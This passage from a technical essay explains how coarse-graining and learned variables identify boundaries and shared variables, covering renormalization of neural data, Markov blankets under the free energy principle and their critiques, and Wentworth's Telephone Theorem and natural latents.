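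Merging two clusters whose activities have equal variance and correlation r multiplies the variance by 2(1 + r). For the exponent to stay at 1.4, this factor must be 2^1.4, or about 2.64, so r must be about 0.32 at every level. Chance correlations would be too weak to produce this. Among 1,000 independent cells recorded at 10,000 independent moments, the most correlated pair has r of about 0.05, which gives an exponent of at most 1.07 at the first step.

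But correlations of this kind don't require the cells to affect one another. In *Latent Dynamical Variables Produce Signatures of Spatiotemporal Criticality in Large Biological Systems*, Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman (2021) simulated cells that respond to a few slowly varying shared inputs and are otherwise independent. The same grouping procedure produced similar scaling, with no tuning to a critical point. In *Scaling and Criticality in a Phenomenological Renormalization Group*, Nicoletti, Suweis and Maritan (2020) tested the procedure on models with known behaviour. In one model with a phase transition, some of the scaling persisted up to 10% away from the critical point.

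The scaling is therefore good evidence that correlations extend across many levels of grouping, but weak evidence about what causes them. The clusters may be enough to predict the activity of the recorded cells, whatever the cause. Predicting what happens when an experimenter silences half of the cells requires knowing the cause, because the silencing would change the activity of the remaining cells if the cells drive one another, but not if they only share an input.

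### When to trust a learned variable

A variable's predictive success is not enough to show that it belongs to a system's physics. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and would fail on a wolf photographed indoors. The philosophy paper *Certifying Learned Variables* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes a stricter test. A learned variable is an "effective variable" if the relationship it supports survives every change that ought not to matter, and it is certified when there are good grounds for believing this. The list of changes must be drawn up independently of the variable's record of success. Otherwise, anyone could explain away a failure by reclassifying the change that caused it as one that matters.

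The learned majority rule passes for three reasons, which Freeborn combines. The theory of universality identifies the changes that shouldn't affect a magnet's critical behaviour, such as changes to the lattice's geometry. Gordon and colleagues' theorem explains why the training objective selects the variable that controls behaviour at long distances. The method also gives correct answers in cases where physicists already know them.

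The third reason is weak when applied to the Ising exponent alone. The three-state Potts model, a two-dimensional magnet whose spins have three possible states instead of two, has ν = 5/6, which is just outside the estimate of 1.0 ± 0.15. The dimer model provides a sharper test. Freeborn reports that a later version of the method, in *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information* (2021), estimated the scaling dimension of the learned field at 1.00037, compared with a theoretical value of 1.

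Freeborn's contrasting case is softness, a variable that a machine-learning method found in glass-forming liquids. When such a liquid cools too quickly to crystallise, most of its particles barely move, while small groups suddenly rearrange. Cubuk and colleagues described each particle by the distances and angles to its neighbours and trained a classifier to distinguish particles about to rearrange from stable ones. Softness is the classifier's score, a weighted sum of these measurements. In simulations, about 90% of the particles about to rearrange had positive softness. The chance of rearranging at temperature T also followed the form expected for crossing an energy barrier, exp[Σ(S) − ΔE(S)/T], where the barrier ΔE varied roughly linearly with the softness S, and Σ does not depend on temperature.

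Researchers can calculate softness, but they haven't identified it with a known physical property such as density or stress. For Freeborn, the more serious problem is that no agreed theory of glasses specifies which changes in material, density or preparation should leave the barrier relation intact. Some theories give local structure no controlling role. Without an agreed theory, testing another hundred liquids wouldn't show which failures count against softness.

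The fitted barriers may also be inaccurate. Freeborn cites a study by Swain, Ridout and Nemenman, who applied the softness procedure to a model whose true barrier they had set. The procedure recovered that barrier from unlimited clean data, but with realistic amounts of data its estimates were systematically too low, even though predictions remained accurate and the exponential form still seemed to fit.

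Freeborn suspends judgement on softness. It could still pass if a theory of glassy dynamics specified in advance which changes are harmless and its predictions then held up. Freeborn sees a start in a model by Ridout, Tah and Liu, in which each particle's softness sets its energy barrier, though the model's intended range is still unsettled. The same demand applies to parameter compression. Many models in biology and elsewhere depend on only a few combinations of their parameters, but without a fixed point we cannot infer from this which systems a learned relationship should extend to.

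A learner with only recorded data could not apply this test even to the Ising model, because two of the three grounds for certification come from theory that physicists worked out without the network. The neuron clusters would not pass at present, since nobody has established which changes to the animal, the task or the set of recorded cells should leave the exponents the same. A learner can discover a good variable from data alone, but it needs a theory of what may vary to know how far to trust the variable.

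### What the variable is supposed to predict

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that features of data are relevant only relative to a task. In the mutual-information method, the task is to predict what lies beyond the buffer. Machta and colleagues asked what late or blurred observations could reveal. In the neuron study, the task was to match another cell's activity at the same moment, and softness was fitted to predict imminent rearrangements. Changing the task can change which variable is relevant, even with the same data and resolution. In the dimer experiment, a learner that had to predict the added spins would need the pairs that were useless for predicting the distant surroundings.

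The researcher also chooses the block. The mutual-information method finds the best summary of a given region but doesn't locate the boundaries between objects. If a block straddles the wall between two magnetic domains, a single summary spin records at best which domain fills more of the block. The neuron procedure chooses its own groups, but it always doubles their size, so it would split a natural group of five cells or add other cells to it.

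Suppose a learner has a molecule-by-molecule record of a closed room where somebody is sitting, and has drawn its block around the person. If it has to predict the temperature of the room in an hour, the best short summary of the block is the heat the person gives off, roughly 100 watts. If it has to predict where the chairs will be, the summary must include whether the person is about to get up. The outline of the body is worth keeping only if the learner has to predict how the air will flow past the person over the next second.

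## Testing whether an agent's boundary holds at another scale

A learner that has to draw its own block around something, such as the person in the closed room, needs a rule for where the block ends. One proposal is to end it at a Markov blanket, a set of variables b given which the inside μ and the outside η are independent:

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b).

Once the learner knows the state of the blanket, further facts about the outside don't help it predict the inside.

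*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not influence, and active states, which the outside does not influence. In the paper's example of a bacterium, the cell's surface supplies the sensory states, and the actin filaments beneath it, part of the cell's scaffolding, supply the active states. This division is part of Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that if a system has such a blanket and has settled into a steady pattern of activity, its inside behaves as if it were inferring what lies outside.

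A system can easily have a Markov blanket without being an agent. In a magnet, for example, the spins along the edge of any block form one. But coarse-graining can destroy a blanket, so a boundary can be tested by finding variables that separate inside from outside at one resolution, coarse-graining the system, and checking whether the remaining variables still separate them.

### Summing out one spin

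The chain of spins passes this test. A spin's blanket is its two neighbours, and if we sum out every second spin, the blanket of each remaining spin is its two new neighbours.

The square lattice fails this test. If one spin has coupling K to its four neighbours, the summed weight of its two orientations depends only on how the neighbours are divided between the two orientations.

| Neighbours | Summed weight | At K = 0.44 |
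|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 2 cosh 4K | 5.98 |
| Three against one | 2 cosh 2K | 2.83 |
| Two against two | 2 | 2.00 |

The four neighbours had no direct links before, so the preference for agreement in this table requires new couplings between them. Pair couplings alone can't reproduce it. With a coupling p for each of the six pairs, the three rows would have weights proportional to e^(6p), 1 and e^(−2p), so in logarithms the first gap would be three times the second. The actual gaps are 0.75 and 0.35. A term for the product of all four spins makes up the difference, and solving for both gives

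pair coupling = (1/8) ln cosh 4K,

four-spin coupling = (1/8) ln cosh 4K − (1/2) ln cosh 2K.

If we colour the lattice like a chessboard and sum out the spins on the black sites, kept spins that are diagonal neighbours share two removed spins. Their coupling is therefore twice that of kept spins on opposite sides of a removed one, which share only that spin. At K = 0.44, almost exactly the transition, the new lattice has a nearest-neighbour coupling of 0.27, a next-neighbour coupling of 0.14 and a four-spin coupling of −0.04.

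The blanket of a single spin has therefore grown from four spins to eight. With the four nearest neighbours fixed, flipping one of the four added spins changes the odds that the central spin points up by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

At the second step, the spins to remove now interact with one another, so the learner can't sum them out one at a time, and removing them generally couples the remaining spins at every distance. No finite layer is then an exact blanket, but the distant couplings are usually weak, so a layer a few spins thick is still a good approximate blanket.

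At low temperatures even that can fail in principle. Van Enter, Fernández and Sokal also considered a learner that keeps every second spin in each direction, one in four overall. If the kept spins around a central one form a chessboard pattern of ups and downs, their pulls on the removed spins cancel. The removed spins then act as a separate magnet, which orders when K is above about 0.76. Once ordered, it carries influence from any distance, so the central spin still depends on kept spins outside the patterned region, however large that region is, and the coarse-grained model has no well-behaved local description. In practice a large chessboard pattern hardly ever occurs at these temperatures, where about 99.7% of the original spins point the same way.

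### Building larger blankets out of smaller ones

Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, does not try to carry one blanket through a change of scale. He draws new blankets at each level:

1. Work out which states directly influence which others, and how strongly.
2. Pick a few densely connected states as the inside of the first "particle".
3. Find their blanket. It contains the states that influence them, the states they influence, and any other states that influence those.
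4. Repeat with the states left over until every state belongs to a particle.
5. Drop the internal states, because they affect other particles only through the blanket.
6. Replace each particle's blanket states with a few combinations that change slowly, and treat the fast combinations as random noise.
7. Treat these slow combinations as the states of the next level, and start again.

At a coarser scale, a cell becomes a point with a few slow variables, and it may be part of the Markov blanket of something larger. Friston concludes that no scale is privileged.

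Friston's test case was a simulated soup of 128 large molecules with a total of 896 states. The molecules formed 18 particles at the next level and two at the level after that. Only five of the 18 had any internal states, and only one of the two did. Friston set the number of internal states per particle by hand at each level, and he acknowledges that a given system can be partitioned into particles in many ways.

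Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2020), in *Parcels and particles*, applied the procedure to a brain scan of one person.

| Level | Particles | States in total | Typical decay time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | About 1 second |
| 2 | 57 | 296 | Longer, up to about 10 seconds for some particles |
| 3 | 5 | 32 | 5 to 10 seconds |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | About 10 seconds |

The particles at the second level roughly match the areas that anatomists distinguish by their cell structure, and those at the third are about the size of lobes. These results are encouraging, but they partly reflect the researchers' decision to rule out most connections longer than 32 mm. Some of the slowing also comes from the method, because step 6 discards whatever decays quickly. The scanner took one image every 3.2 seconds, so the one-second decay times come from a fitted model.

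The boundaries are also strange. The first particle at the second level had one internal state, 29 active states and 44 sensory states, so its boundary, or blanket, contained all but one of its states. The whole particle is a reasonable guide to what belongs to a brain area, but the blanket within it is much less informative.

Step 6 has a deeper problem. Removing a fast state creates links between the states it was connected to, just as removing a spin from the square lattice created links between its neighbours. Suppose particle A's slow state influences a fast state in B at a rate of 0.1 per second, and this fast state influences C's slow state at the same rate and decays at a rate of 1 per second. A then influences C indirectly at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 / 1 = 0.01 per second, even with no direct link between them. If C's slow state takes ten seconds to decay, its decay rate is 0.1 per second,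 ten times the indirect influence. If both couplings were three times as strong, the indirect influence would be 0.09 per second, nearly equal to the decay rate.

Friston treats this influence as noise in his equations. He justifies this by assuming that fast states change much faster than slow ones and, for some results, that the particles are similar enough for their fast and slow states to be uncoupled. *From pixels to planning* (2025) uses the recursion to motivate renormalising generative models, and asserts that any randomly driven system with sparse coupling and a blanket partition is renormalisable. Under Friston's assumptions, the equations keep the same form at the next level. Whether the sparse pattern of links also carries over depends on the size of the omitted terms, which someone would have to measure for each system.

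Friston acknowledges another limitation of his method, which is that it assigns fixed components to the blanket. The gas molecules at the edge of a candle flame are always changing, as are the components of a cell membrane over days and a firm's staff over decades. A learner with nanosecond resolution might never detect the change, while one with a resolution of a century would find none of the original components. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) therefore lets components move in and out of the blanket. The paper lists flames, travelling waves and living creatures as things that earlier methods seemed to exclude.

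### Blankets that leak

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found two definitions of a blanket in the literature. The first requires that the inside and outside not act on each other directly. The second is the statistical condition at the start of this section, applied to a system's states at a single moment. Biehl and colleagues gave counterexamples showing that neither condition implies the other.

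Someone who expects a wall to block correlations may find this odd, but a small example shows how it happens. Let one blanket variable b fluctuate at random and push on a variable x inside and a variable y outside, each with strength c. All three relax towards zero at the same rate, set to 1, and receive independent noise of equal strength. Nothing passes directly between x and y. Yet given the present value of b, their correlation is

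c² / (4 + c²).

The correlation between x and y given b isn't zero because both still show the effects of b's recent values, which its present value doesn't fully reveal. For c = 1 the correlation is 0.2, which a learner could notice in a few dozen independent snapshots. For c = 0.1 it is 0.0025, and the learner would need about 160,000 snapshots just to bring the sampling error down to the size of the correlation.

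A learner with the whole history of b would find no leak, because given that history, x and y would differ from their expected paths only by independent noise. So whether b is a blanket depends on the time resolution. Someone who sees a cell's membrane only in occasional snapshots will find correlations between the cell's inside and outside that a continuous record of the membrane would explain. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection* works with paths over time, which suits this problem better than a definition based on a single moment.

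Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, calculated the leak for weakly coupled linear systems in general. To leading order, it is proportional to the sum of the products of the blanket's influences on the two sides, as in the example. It vanishes if the terms happen to cancel, if influence runs in one direction around a loop, or if the blanket has two layers with no shortcuts across them. With stronger coupling, even these loops and layers generally leak unless all influences are symmetric. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the free energy principle's conditions hold only in a very narrow range of parameters.

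That conclusion concerns exact blankets. Aguilera and colleagues accept that the blanket condition holds approximately when couplings are very weak, and a learner with limited data can't tell a leak of 0.0025 from none. But such weak coupling is unlikely in a living cell, because its membrane strongly affects what happens inside.

The principle also restricts circulating flows, the steady round trips between states that occur only in systems kept away from equilibrium. Aguilera and colleagues found that, at leading order, the parts must influence each other symmetrically once the forbidden flows are removed, so an organism would have to be affected by its senses exactly as strongly as it affects them. Biehl and colleagues made a related point about the simplified bacterium, in which outside, surface, filaments and interior form a chain. The surface never acts directly on the interior and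 the filaments never act directly on the outside, so calling the surface sensory and the filaments active is questionable.

In their reply to Biehl and colleagues, Friston and colleagues agreed that neither condition implies the other. They said that the principle applies only where both hold, and that early versions had not made this explicit. They also relaxed the ban on circulating flows to allow them between the outside and the sensory states, and between the inside and the active states. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derived the exact conditions under which sparse coupling produces a blanket when the steady state is Gaussian, including in nonlinear systems. They leave open whether realistic models meet these conditions, which must be known before the result can be applied to cells or firms.

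The dispute over inference is separate from the one over boundaries, because a boundary could be real even if nothing inside it infers anything. Biehl and colleagues gave a counterexample to the original lemma that linked a blanket to inference. Aguilera and colleagues objected that the later versions describe average tendencies, which can be of little use in predicting what one system does next. They compared this to the claim that organisms maximise fitness on average, which doesn't predict the behaviour of any particular animal. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) replied that Aguilera and colleagues had misread two of the free energy principle's central quantities and where their minima lie, but credited the critique with improving understanding of the theory's scope.

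Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object to how people use the concept and separate "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is a feature of a model, and identifies which variables the modeller can ignore. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a physical boundary between an agent and the world. Finding a Pearl blanket doesn't establish a Friston blanket without further assumptions, and different models of one system have different blankets. On the square lattice, for example, the same spin has four neighbours in its blanket under one description and eight under another.

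Friston, Da Costa and Parr would define a "thing" as whatever has a Markov blanket. This is consistent, but it means that blankets can't be used as evidence that a boundary people already draw is the right one.

### How much of its own future a system carries

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, don't look for a boundary layer. They treat an individual as something that carries information from its past into its future, and allow this to be a matter of degree. Let S be the system's present state, E the state of its environment and S′ the system's next state. Everything that the present reveals about S′ can be divided in two ways:

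I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E).

Three of these terms give three kinds of individuality:

- **Organismal:** I(S′; S), the number of bits that the system's own past provides about its future.
- **Colonial:** I(S′; S | E), the number of bits its past provides once the environment is known.
- **Driven:** I(S′; E | S), the number of bits the environment adds once the system's own past is known.

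The formulas contain no term for a physical boundary, so a firm with staff in six cities can qualify. Krakauer and colleagues intend the method to apply at any level, from molecules to cultures.

The scores depend heavily on the resolution. Suppose a group has 101 members who each vote yes or no in every round. Each member independently votes with the previous round's majority with probability 0.6.

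| System | Interval | Entropy of the description | Organismal: I(S′; S) | Driven: I(S′; E \| S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 round | 1 bit | 0.001 bits | 0.028 bits |
| All 101 votes | 1 round | 99 bits | Under 1 bit | None |
| The majority | 1 round | 1 bit | 0.86 bits | None |
| The majority | 100 rounds | 1 bit | 0.0002 bits | None |

A learner that follows one member finds almost no individuality, because what little it can predict comes from the rest of the group. A learner that records only the majority finds strong individuality, but not if it looks only once every hundred rounds, because the majority flips by chance about once every 50 rounds.

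The second row is included because coarse-graining a fixed system can never increase the number of bits its past provides about its future. In this example, the majority can be calculated from the full list of votes, so it can't provide more bits than the list does. The coarser description instead increases the proportion of bits that are predictable. Less than one of the full list's 99 bits is predictable, compared with 0.86 of the majority's single bit. Krakauer and colleagues argue that adaptive systems reduce their own uncertainty through coarse-graining, and the example shows how much they can gain from it. Two learners can therefore rank the same candidates differently if one counts predictable bits and the other compares proportions.

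A high score isn't evidence of agency. A stone's position also scores well, because it predicts the stone's next position very well. The method is better at showing at what resolution and over what time interval something persists than at showing what kind of thing it is.

### When an agent amplifies a small detail

Near the fixed points of physics, most microscopic details fade as the scale grows, but some microscopic details of agents seem to have larger effects at larger scales. A one-letter change in the gene FGFR3 causes achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism. This difference of a few atoms in a single egg or sperm can make an adult about 40 centimetres shorter. If details like this don't fade, perhaps a learner can't describe agents at coarse resolution at all.

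The reply is that an amplified detail does not stay small. A fertilised egg needs about 45 rounds of doubling to produce the 30 trillion or so cells of an adult, and nearly all of the cells that have a nucleus inherit the changed letter. Almost any scrap of tissue then reveals it. Even a test that misreads one cell in three or four would give the right answer if the learner took the majority of a hundred cells. The mutation has become a property of the whole body, and a learner that can't see cells can still measure height. (The Telephone Theorem makes a related idea precise, for information that passes through a long chain of intermediaries.)

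The reply is right about most of what happens in a body. Both copies of the genome contain at most about 12 billion bits. The microscopic detail of a 70 kg person can be estimated from the entropy of an equal mass of water, which is about 3 × 10²⁸ bits. The genome could therefore amplify fewer than one in 10¹⁸ of those bits.

The agent's own machinery determines which details can affect it. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, call this internal coarse-graining. In models of cell signalling, the rules by which molecules interact set the finest distinctions that can make a difference to the cell, so arrangements that differ only in finer detail have the same effect. Their other example is the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because warmth usually means that oxygen will soon run out. Temperature is an average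 over a vast number of molecules, so an outside learner could use the same variable without tracking the molecules.

But the reply works only after the DNA has been copied. Most children with achondroplasia have parents of average height and carry a new mutation. A learner with coarse resolution could know that the condition affects roughly one birth in 25,000 but would have no way to tell which birth, so it has to represent the event as chance.

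A chance event like a mutation that alters a whole body doesn't fit Friston's recursion well, because it is one large jump. In the recursion, the noise at each level is a mixture of many small fluctuations from the level below, so the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian, and it shrinks as the scale grows. The recursion can represent the mutation afterwards as a new value of a slow variable, but the noise term gives the wrong probability for it beforehand.

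The period before the detail becomes visible can also be long. A tumour of one cubic centimetre contains about a billion cells, so the first cell and its descendants must double 30 times to produce it. At a hundred days per doubling, this takes more than eight years. During that time, a learner that can't see anything smaller than a centimetre has no variable for the tumour, although the patient's future may depend on it. A learner with fine resolution has the first cell in its record, but must know which of the body's 30 trillion cells to watch.

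In most of these cases, amplification leaves the boundary intact. A body with achondroplasia has as definite an outline as any other, and only the numbers that describe the body have changed. Occasionally, amplification changes how many people or firms there are. An early embryo may split into identical twins, and a single signature can merge two firms. A learner with coarse resolution would count the people or firms correctly afterwards, but it could not have predicted the change from its own variables.

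## When two learners at different resolutions must share a variable

Growth can copy a mutation throughout a body, but most molecular details exist in only one place, and collisions wipe them out within a short distance. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has worked out conditions under which a detail can reach a distant observer and conditions under which two observers must share a variable for it.

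### Information that passes through many layers

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem takes its name from the game in which each player whispers a message to the next. It concerns a chain M₁ → M₂ → M₃ → …, where each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. The layers may be shells of air around a hot toaster, or snapshots of a gas at successive moments. Wentworth's formal statement, in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that in the limit of many layers, everything Mₙ reveals about M₁ passes through a summary fₙ(Mₙ) that obeys

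fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

An equation of this kind is a deterministic constraint, because the value in one layer fixes the value in the next. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), wrote out a full proof, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The information about M₁ cannot increase from one layer to the next, since each layer depends on M₁ only through the previous one.
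2. It cannot fall below zero either, so it levels off.
3. After that, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ reveal almost the same amount about M₁, and the predictions of M₁ that they support nearly coincide.
4. The summary fₙ(Mₙ) is that prediction, meaning the probabilities of the possible values of M₁ given Mₙ.

In a sealed, isolated box of gas, collisions quickly amplify any uncertainty about where the molecules are, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay constant. These three quantities determine the temperature, density and pressure, so they are enough for long-range predictions about the gas.

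Some readers find the theorem close to a tautology, since a quantity that never rises and can't go below zero must level off. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix by Jenner, Lang and Chan, points out that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary. Even a chain that passes on every detail satisfies it, though Wentworth has sometimes cited the theorem as a reason to expect short summaries.

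The constraint also need not hold exactly at any finite layer. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, with a random error of typical size σ in each, and throws the first piece away. Repeating this with every new piece doubles the number of pieces each round. No piece matches the one it copies, but after n rounds their average length typically differs from the first piece's by σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which is always less than σ. If each round instead makes a single copy of the last piece, the typical error grows to 10σ after 100 rounds.

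Another objection is that information can disappear and come back. A player who mishears can ask again, and a book can restore an idea that everyone had forgotten. The theorem still holds, because the information was in the speaker's memory or in the book all along, and a proper layer has to include both. But a layer may then have to include much of the world.

Error correction matters most in chains of finite length. Suppose a one-bit message passes through 1,000 layers, and each layer has a 1% chance of flipping it. The final message is then no better than a guess. If each layer holds three copies and resets them all to the majority, the final message is right 78% of the time, and with five copies 99% of the time. An infinite chain loses the bit whether it holds one, three or five copies, so the theorem puts all three methods in the same class. Cells that repair their DNA and firms that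 keep backups are finite cases. Jenner, Lang and Chan suggest looking in finite chains for plateaus where the shared information stays nearly constant over many layers.

The information that survives can also depend on direction. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the host imagines a house with one antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons* and another that broadcasts the residents' heart rates. Wentworth agrees that layers drawn along different beams would give different summaries. His *Abstractions as Redundant Information* therefore proposes a definition that doesn't depend on direction. It repeatedly discards one variable and redraws it at random, using its probabilities given the other variables. Only information held in more than one place can survive this. Even when a coin toss has a written record, the original value is lost if the record is wrong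 10% of the time. After 20 redraws, the correlation with the original toss is about 1%. The proofs for this version are sketches, and Jenner and colleagues could not confirm that its link to the Telephone Theorem can be made rigorous.

### Mediation and redundancy

A later result applies to finite systems and needs no chain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂, and two properties that a variable can have:

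- **Mediation:** given the variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so it accounts for everything they share.
- **Redundancy:** the variable can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

Their theorem is that any variable Λ that mediates between the parts determines any variable R that is readable from each part. The exact case takes only a few steps:

1. R is readable from each part, so R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.
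2. Fix the value of Λ. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂).
3. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are the same quantity, and a quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary.
4. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of R.

Real variables meet these conditions only approximately. Let ε_med be the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known, and let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about R, in bits, that remains for someone who knows just one part. Then the uncertainty about R given Λ is at most

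ε_med + 2ε_red.

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses the coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. Both batches usually have the same majority, but the majorities can differ when the bias is close to one half, which makes ε_red about 0.058 bits. The uncertainty about the majority given the bias is therefore at most 0.12 bits, and a direct calculation puts it at about 0.04.

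The size of the parts also matters. A single toss is weak evidence of the majority, so Wentworth and Lorell advise splitting a long series into two large halves instead of treating every toss as a part. Their standard physical example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Distant regions have the same temperature, and chaos makes the rest of their molecular detail independent. But estimating the temperature from the kinetic energies of N molecules gives a typical fractional error of √(2/(3N)). In ordinary air, a cube 1 µm wide contains about 25 million molecules, and the typical error is 0.05 degrees. A cube 10 nm wide contains about 25 molecules, and the typical error is 50 degrees.

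*Abstractions as Redundant Information* suggests estimating a gear's rotation from the velocities of the hundred or so atoms in a patch a few nanometres wide, but that patch is too small for a single look. The rim of a steel gear 10 cm across, turning 1,000 times a minute, moves at about 5 metres a second. At room temperature, thermal motion gives the average velocity of a hundred iron atoms an error of about 21 metres a second at any one instant. An estimate accurate to 1% needs about 16 million atoms, which fill a cube 60 nm wide. A learner that looks only once and treats each nanometre-sized patch as a separate part would not find the rotation in any of them.

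### Translating between two models

A natural latent is a variable that mediates between two parts of the observations, meaning that the parts are independent given its value, and that can be determined from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell use natural latents to decide when one learner can express its variables in terms of another's. They assume that both learners divide the observations into the same parts, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to them. Each learner also has a variable that mediates between the parts, but the two variables may look nothing alike. The first learner can be sure that its variable is a function of the second learner's, whatever that may be, exactly when the first learner's variable is a natural latent.

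Half of this follows directly from the theorem about mediation and redundancy. A natural latent is readable from each part, so any variable that mediates determines it. The other half holds because X₁ and X₂ are themselves mediators. Once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it, so X₁ mediates between the two, and the same is true of X₂. The second learner might use either one as its mediator, so a variable that it is certain to determine must be readable from both.

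If both learners have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two differ only in how they label the values. A natural latent is also the smallest mediating variable, in that every other mediating variable contains it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect learners with limited memory or bandwidth to tend towards natural latents, much as the information bottleneck favours short summaries.

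None of this guarantees that a natural latent exists. An exact one requires a quantity that each part determines on its own with certainty, and that leaves the parts independent once it is known. Most pairs of variables have no such quantity. For example, two neighbouring spins in the chain with K = 1 agree 88% of the time, so they share information, but neither determines anything about the other with certainty.

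The web version of *Natural Latents* records two further limits. It originally announced a proof that whenever a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent approximately exists, so does the strict kind, but the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem is still open. According to a reply in the comments, the theorems are also not always robust when the learners' probabilities for the observations agree only approximately, though a version based on algorithmic information theory is robust.

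### When one learner sees less than the other

Learners at different resolutions don't meet the assumption of shared observations at all. Suppose a fine learner records X₁ and X₂, the positions of all the molecules in two regions, and a coarse learner records only g(X₁) and g(X₂), such as the density in each. They can't agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, because the coarse learner has no such variables. Wentworth and Lorell don't treat this case, but their theorem implies that part of the guarantee remains. The argument is an inference from their result, not a claim they make:

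1. Let R be readable from g(X₁) alone and from g(X₂) alone.
2. Anyone who has X₁ can calculate g(X₁), and from that R. The same holds for X₂, so R is readable from each part of the fine record.
3. Let Λ be any variable in the fine learner's model that mediates between X₁ and X₂.
4. By the theorem, Λ determines R.

The learners now need to agree only on the coarse data, meaning that the fine learner's model must give the right probabilities for g(X₁) and g(X₂). The error bound also holds, because X₁ leaves no more uncertainty about R than g(X₁) does.

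The guarantee holds in only one direction. Two flasks of bacteria grown from a single cell share its genome, and a learner that sequences DNA can read that genome from either flask. A learner that records only how cloudy each flask is can't recover the genome. A variable that fully explains the connection between the two cloudiness readings doesn't have to contain the genome either.

Each coarse reading must also depend on only one of the fine learner's parts. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent coin tosses, but the coarse learner's instrument blurs them so that both of its readings show the total number of heads. A fine learner needs no variable to mediate between X₁ and X₂, and its model may contain nothing that determines the total. To avoid this, the two regions must be further apart than the width of the coarse learner's blur. If the parts are measured at different times, the gap between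 them must likewise be longer than the instrument's exposure time.

Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only what information the fine learner's model contains, not how the model organises it. A complete list of the molecules in one region mediates between the two regions, and so does any scrambled version of that list. Both determine R, but neither contains R as a separate variable or marks a boundary where the coarse learner would draw one.

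### A variable that exists only within a window

The time between observations also determines whether there is a variable to share. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period while everything else is thoroughly mixed. That component should then be an approximate natural latent between the start and the end of the period.

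The simplest example has four states, grouped into pair A (A₁ and A₂) and pair B (B₁ and B₂). At each step, the system crosses to a random member of the other pair with probability 0.0001. Otherwise, it switches to the other member of its own pair with probability 0.1. The two parts are the current state and the state after a number of steps called the lag. The candidate variable is the current state's pair label, A or B. All amounts in the table are in bits.

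| Lag in steps | Information the two states share | Shared information that the pair label misses | Uncertainty about the label, given the later state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 0.53 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0.95 | Almost none | 0.045 |
| 500 | 0.72 | Almost none | 0.28 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | Almost none | 0.90 |
| 50,000 | Almost none | Almost none | 1.00 |

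After one step, the label is easy to read from the later state, but it does not mediate between the earlier and later states, because the system is probably still in the same member of the pair. After 50 steps, the later state no longer carries information about which member the system started in, and the label is a natural latent to within about 0.05 bits. After 50,000 steps, the information about the starting label is gone too. The shared information therefore has a plateau near one bit, of the kind that Jenner, Lang and Chan suggest looking for. The Telephone Theorem describes only what happens beyond the plateau, when no shared information remains.

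If a learner accepts an error of up to 0.1 bits in each of the last two columns, the label is a natural latent for lags from 5 to about 130 steps. The upper limit is much shorter than the average wait of 10,000 steps between crossings because the chance that the label has changed reaches 1.3% by then, which is enough to cause 0.1 bits of uncertainty. If crossings were about 27 times as frequent, the label would become unreliable before the system lost the information about the member, and no lag would meet both conditions.

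The window therefore requires scale separation in time. Turbulent air lacks this separation because, whatever lag a learner chooses, some eddies will have lost only part of their motion by then.

One learner watching the four-state system records its exact state at every step, and it can find the label by comparing records 50 steps apart. Another records the exact state only once every 50,000 steps. Its record looks like a series of independent draws from four equally likely states, so no analysis of it will reveal the pairs.

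The third learner records only the pair label, at every step. For this learner, the label is a natural latent even at a lag of one step, to within 0.002 bits, because the record contains no information about members that the label would omit. A coarser record can therefore make the label a natural latent at shorter lags, provided that the learner still observes often enough. The one-way guarantee also applies here, because the first learner's variable must carry both the member and the label to mediate between neighbouring steps, and so determines the label that the third learner uses.

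### A cell, a person and a firm

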